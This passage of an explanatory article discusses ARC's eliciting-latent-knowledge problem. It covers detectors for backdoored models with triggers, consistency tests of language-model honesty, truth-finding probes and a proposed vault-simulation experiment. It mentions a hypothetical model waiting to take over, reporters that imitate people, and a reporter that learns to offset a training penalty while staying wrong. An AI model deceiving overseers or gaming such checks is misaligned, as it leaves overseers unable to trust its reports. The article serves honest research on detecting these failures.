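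This would remove several weaknesses of the correlation test. It could judge one forecast at a time. The owner wouldn't need to trust the reporter or know whether *X* connects tampering with a successful defence. In ARC's example, an ideal detector would flag the 4,900 futures with tampering and accept the 51 in which the vault worked without it.

No such detector exists for the vault, so ARC suggested easier problems to start with. In one, a developer trains a model to misbehave on certain trigger inputs, and the detector has to recognise those inputs from how the model processes them. In another, which has the same structure as the vault, a language model outputs a statement that at least one of two propositions is true, and the detector has to tell which one the model believes.

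It is also unclear how different an explanation has to be before it counts as abnormal. In a 2023 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Mark Xu, who co-wrote ARC's 2021 report, considered a model that is trained on only the first 40 days and behaves well only until day 50. The explanation for its good behavior depends on the date being below 50, so the detector should raise an alarm on day 50. But a detector that reacts whenever something that was constant in training changes would also raise an alarm the first time a harmless model was given an input from a new year.

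Xu hoped that a harmless model would use the same reasoning on new inputs, just as a method for adding small numbers also works on larger ones. Filan objected that a description of the reasoning general enough to cover new situations might also cover a model that had always been waiting for a chance to take over, in which case the detector would classify the takeover as normal.

ARC is still working on explanations of this kind. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes a plan to find explanations for how neural networks behave in training, use them to predict how the networks will behave elsewhere, and build a better training loss from those predictions. Such explanations might also allow a loss that, unlike the correlation penalty, depends on what causes a pattern. He thinks it less likely than not that finding explanations will be about as tractable as training the networks, and gives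 ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

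## What have experiments on language models shown about judging honesty from patterns of answers?

No published experiment appears to have tested ARC's correlation check on a trained reporter. Researchers have run related tests of whether a model's answers are consistent with each other and with its decisions. Recent models' answers are often consistent with each other, but a human simulator's answers could be just as consistent, so these tests mostly do not answer ARC's question.

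### Comparing what a model says with what it does

The closest test also checks for an independence that truthful answers should have. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, described patients to language models. In separate conversations, they asked how likely each patient was to have a disease and whether to diagnose it. If the stated probability contains everything the model has inferred about the disease, the decision and the true state should be conditionally independent given that probability. This means that among patients with the same stated probability, those the model diagnoses should be ill no more often than the others.

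Yamin and colleagues write that an agent must "know more than they say" if its decisions contain information that its stated probabilities leave out. Suppose a model gives each of 200 patients a 30% chance of having a disease and diagnoses it in 100 of them. If about 30 patients in each group of 100 are ill, the test detects no such information. If 45 of the diagnosed patients and only 15 of the others are ill, the diagnoses contain information that is missing from the stated probabilities.

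The test assumes only that a patient's details affect the decision through the model's belief about the disease. It allows some randomness in the decisions and doesn't require knowing how the model weighs a missed disease against a false alarm.

A similar test could detect some human simulators. In ARC's example, a human simulator that states probabilities gives tampering a 50.3% chance in all 4,951 futures where the diamond looks safe. If the same system also decides whether to send a guard, and bases that decision on what the predictor has inferred, it will send a guard in the 4,900 futures with tampering but not in the other 51, even though its stated probability is the same in all of them. A system that based both its answers and its decisions on the human's beliefs would pass the test. The test also requires knowing the true state of each case, which the vault's owner doesn't know.

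Yamin and colleagues tested four models on four diagnostic tasks. The models were GPT-5 with high reasoning, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. All 16 pairings of model and task failed the independence test. The researchers measured how much information the decisions added by predicting who was ill from the stated probability alone, then from the probability and the decision together. Including the decision reduced the squared error by about 5% on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning and for DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for Llama. The reduction was clearly above zero in only half of the 16 pairings. The stronger models' stated probabilities therefore left out some information, but usually not much.

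A failure doesn't necessarily mean that the model is withholding anything. The probability and the decision came from separate conversations, in which the model may have reasoned differently. Two imperfect judgments of the same patient will usually predict illness better than one, even if both are sincere.

A model can also pass the test without being honest. One that chose its probabilities and decisions at random would pass, because its decisions would be unrelated to who was ill. Yamin and colleagues therefore also tested whether decisions shifted in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. The decisions clearly followed this pattern in 9 of the 16 pairings and clearly violated it in one. A model that passes both tests behaves like some roughly rational agent that believes what it says, but a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could too.

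### One belief behind many answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked whether a single number could explain a model's answers to many questions about the same fact. They used 500 cases in each of three settings: testing patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they asked a model 16 questions. One asked for a probability, two offered a range of answers, and 13 asked for decisions, such as whether to accept a bet at certain odds.

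They then inferred a "latent belief" between 0 and 1 from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. The main measure was how often the predictions ranked two cases in the right order, where random guessing would score 50%. For highly capable models, the score was between 80% and 95%. Weaker models' answers were much less predictable.

For the best models, the single stated probability accounted for more than 90% of the predictive performance above chance. For example, if chance were 50%, all the other answers together scored 90%, and the stated probability alone scored 87%, the share would be 37/40, or 92.5%. These models' stated probabilities were therefore good summaries of whatever guided their other answers.

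If a model based its stated probabilities on a person's beliefs but its decisions on its own beliefs, it would need two numbers instead of one. Smolin and Wilder tried a version with two numbers and found no detectable improvement. This is mild evidence against such a split in ordinary use, but the experiment did not reward the models for imitating a mistaken person.

The experiment also doesn't show whose belief the number represents. If a human simulator answered 16 questions about tampering, the probability the human assigns to tampering would explain its answers very well. Each set of questions also concerned only one fact, whereas ARC's correlation is between answers about two.

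Smolin and Wilder also measured how much a model's belief depends on its reasoning in a particular conversation. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about each case several times, then sampled several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. Differences between the pieces of reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in the probabilities for a given case. This supports the innocent explanation for some of the failures that Yamin and colleagues found. It also means anyone testing a reporter should ask about both causes in the same conversation, because differences in reasoning between conversations could weaken the correlation.

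### Checking answers against the laws of probability

A consistency check can find mistakes even when nobody knows the right answer. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to forecast events years away. If a model gives a 70% chance that something will happen and a 50% chance that it won't, at least one answer must be wrong. They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called it strong if it exceeded 0.2. They also tried telling GPT-4 to work out the opposite question first and answer both together.

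| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo, strong violations | GPT-4 | GPT-4, told to answer the opposite question too |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| The same question in different words | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |
| Quantities that can only rise or only fall | 42.0% | 16.0% | Not tested |

The instruction improved results on the check it targeted, but results on the other two got slightly worse or stayed about the same. Newer models are probably more consistent, but greater ability doesn't remove every inconsistency. Fluri and colleagues also tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any human. In positions without pawns, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change who is winning. Yet in 0.09% of 200,000 such positions, doing so changed Leela's evaluation by more than 0.5 on a scale from −1 (certain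 loss) to 1 (certain win). A search that targeted inconsistencies found up to nine times as many large ones as random sampling, which supports ARC's suggestion to choose tests adversarially.

Whether inconsistency predicts inaccuracy depends on the consistency check. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, applied ten checks to forecasts from eight language models, with and without step-by-step reasoning. They compared each forecaster's violations with its Brier score, the average squared difference between its probabilities and the actual outcomes. A lower score is better, so a positive correlation means less consistent forecasters were less accurate.

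| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| P(*A*) × P(*B* given *A*) = P(*A* and *B*) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| An event and its opposite sum to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| P(*A* or *B*) lies within its possible limits | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

For comparison, the forecasters' error rates on a general knowledge test had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with their Brier scores. The first check in the table correlated considerably more strongly with those scores. But there were few forecasters, and Paleka and colleagues note that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, which accounts for part of the correlation.

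The first check is also the most similar to ARC's, because it concerns how often two things happen together. But any coherent set of beliefs passes all ten of these checks, including the beliefs of a person who is wrong about the vault, so a human simulator that reasons perfectly from those beliefs would pass too. ARC's check can catch such a simulator only because the owner adds a fact about the world, that tampering and a successful defence are independent.

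The ten checks might catch a simulator that copies people's reasoning mistakes. One check requires the probability of an event to be a weighted average of its probability when another event happens and its probability when that event doesn't. The average answers of Rottman and Hastie's students break this rule, so a reporter that copied those answers would fail the check.

In an experiment by Paleka and colleagues, making forecasts more consistent didn't reliably make them more accurate. Their forecaster asked GPT-4o-mini several related questions and adjusted its answers to fit together. This improved consistency on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably on other checks. They also point out that a forecaster that always says 50% passes several checks without using any information about the questions. The experiment adjusted finished answers and did not train the model, so it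 is only indirect evidence about a training penalty. It is still an example of a system improving on a pattern without reliably improving on what the pattern was meant to measure.

### Looking for truth inside the model

Other researchers have used consistency to search a model's internal activations for its beliefs. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search, which needs no labels. It takes a yes-or-no question and gives the model two versions, one answered "Yes" and one answered "No". A probe converts the model's activations for each version into a probability that the answer is true, *p*₊ for "Yes" and *p*₋ for "No". Training the probe minimizes

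loss = [*p*₊ − (1 − *p*₋)]² + min(*p*₊, *p*₋)²

The first part is small when the two probabilities sum to 1. The second part prevents the probe from always answering 50%. The researchers hoped that few things in a model's activations besides truth would behave this way.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss can't identify truth. A probe can track any yes-or-no feature of the questions, such as whether they mention a banana, by giving *p*₊ = 1 and *p*₋ = 0 when the feature is present and the reverse when it is absent. Both parts of the loss are then zero. The proof doesn't show that training would find such probes.

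Farquhar and colleagues found that trained probes often detect something other than the correct answer. In one experiment, the task was to tell whether a movie review was positive, and the prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice. Probes on the language model Chinchilla mostly recovered Alice's opinion and failed to recover the review's actual sentiment. This looks like a small version of the human simulator, but the researchers give another explanation that fits equally well. The probe might only have detected whether Alice's word, "positive" or "negative", matched the word at the end of the prompt.

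A second experiment makes the simulated-opinion explanation more plausible. In the prompt's examples, Alice answered correctly except about companies, and the prompt didn't include her answer to the new question. Almost half of the probes trained with contrast-consistent search gave the wrong answer that Alice would be expected to give about companies. The probes differed only in their random starting values. Two simpler methods that don't use consistency were less affected.

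Farquhar and colleagues expect methods with more elaborate consistency requirements to have similar trouble, because a simulated person's beliefs also satisfy those requirements. In ARC's check, those beliefs are consistent within each future but not necessarily across many futures, where the human simulator's strange correlation appears.

Later work has confirmed that these methods tend to find whatever is most prominent to the model. Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, searched for logically consistent labels that a model could predict from one another. As a deliberately impossible case, they defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun. Their method did no better than guessing, because nothing about the idea of a good poem suggests that preference.

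In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of methods. One task was to pick the correct solution to a math problem. When the prompt said that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points. Another task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, but nearly all the methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead.

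Canavan and colleagues also studied rare events, which matter for the vault because tampering is rare. The methods had to rank safe computer commands above malicious ones after training on examples that were 99% or 100% safe. Only a probe trained on labelled answers to a much easier task scored above 0.75, where 0.5 is chance. It reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one. Combining several methods helped somewhat, but not reliably. These results count against relying on simple consistency, but the study didn't test the correlation check or more sophisticated consistency requirements such as ARC's.

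### A direct experiment

To test ARC's check directly, an experimenter needs to know what really happened in each episode, and a simulated vault would make that possible. Tampering and a successful defence against the robber would occur independently in the simulation, and the camera would show a diamond if either happened. For plans with *X*, tampering would have a 49% chance and a successful defence 1%, as in ARC's example.

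The predictor would be a neural network that learns to generate complete records of episodes. The records should include some sensor readings that differ between tampering and a successful defence. Otherwise the network could predict the camera footage correctly without representing which cause produced it. The experimenter could fit a probe with the true labels to confirm that the network's internal state contains the answer.

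The limited observer would be a program that sees only the plan and the footage and always gives each cause a 1% chance. If the predictor learns the true rates, the probability gap will be the same as in ARC's example. One reporter would learn from the true causes, and the other from complete stories sampled according to the observer's probabilities. Both would read the predictor's internal state and choose one of the four combinations of tampering and safety. Training runs can give different results, as they did for Harris and colleagues, so the experimenter should train several reporters of each kind.

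The next table gives the phi coefficients to expect in three simulated worlds. The last column is for a reporter that learns from a less ideal observer, which judges each case by imagining ten examples, as Davis and Rehder think people do.

| What *X* does | Learns from the truth | Learns from the ideal observer | Learns from the ten-example observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps tampering (diamond looks safe 49.5% of the time) | 0 | −0.32 | −0.03 |
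| Nothing (2%) | 0 | 0 | +0.26 |
| Causes tampering or a defence, 25% each, but never both (50%) | −0.33 | −0.32 | −0.03 |

If the first two kinds of reporter match the first row, ARC's calculation holds for trained networks. The second row would show whether the correlation depends on the probability gap, as it should for the ideal observer. The experimenter could also lower the rate of tampering gradually. With the diamond looking safe 10% of the time, the ideal observer's phi should shrink to −0.04. In the third row, the causes are connected but the observer thinks they are independent. The check can't tell the first two reporters apart there, so a tester unaware of the connection would reject the honest one.

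If the reporter that learns from the ideal observer shows no correlation in the first row, it may have learned to name only the most likely combination of events. Asking it for the probability of each combination would show whether it had learned the observer's beliefs but gave answers that hid the correlation. If the reporter that learns from the truth shows a correlation there, its own errors must be the cause, since the simulation makes the two events independent. The check would then be rejecting reporters for inaccuracy rather than imitation.

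A zero correlation wouldn't prove that a reporter uses the predictor's internal state, because a reporter that looked only at the footage and sampled its explanations using the true probabilities would also produce one. The experimenter should also compare the answers with the true causes in each episode.

Training an imitator on purpose doesn't show that ordinary training would produce one. To test that, an experimenter could train a third kind of reporter only on episodes where the evidence is clear and the observer's beliefs match the truth. Under Friedl and colleagues' theorem, such training could produce either an honest reporter or an imitator. If the reporter misses hidden tampering and shows the negative correlation, the check has detected an imitator that wasn't trained deliberately. If it misses the tampering without showing the correlation, the check fails in the case it was designed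 for. If it reports the tampering correctly, clear labels were enough in this world, and the experimenter would need a harder world to learn whether the check is useful.

Repeating the experiment in many simulated worlds would show how often the check catches imitators and how often it rejects honest reporters. The two causes should be connected in some of the worlds, and the people running the check shouldn't know which. They would have to rely on a description of the vault's design, as a real owner would.

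The experimenter could penalize the correlation during training for some properties and test the reporter on others. If the correlation disappeared and the reporter began to report hidden tampering, the penalty would have favored honesty, but if the answers stayed wrong, the reporter would have learned to compensate. Christiano and colleagues sketch a way to compensate in which the reporter finds properties that should produce a correlation, works out its direction, and shifts the answers the other way without changing what they imply about the footage. Repeating the test with larger and larger predictors would show whether compensating gets harder as fast as honest translation does.
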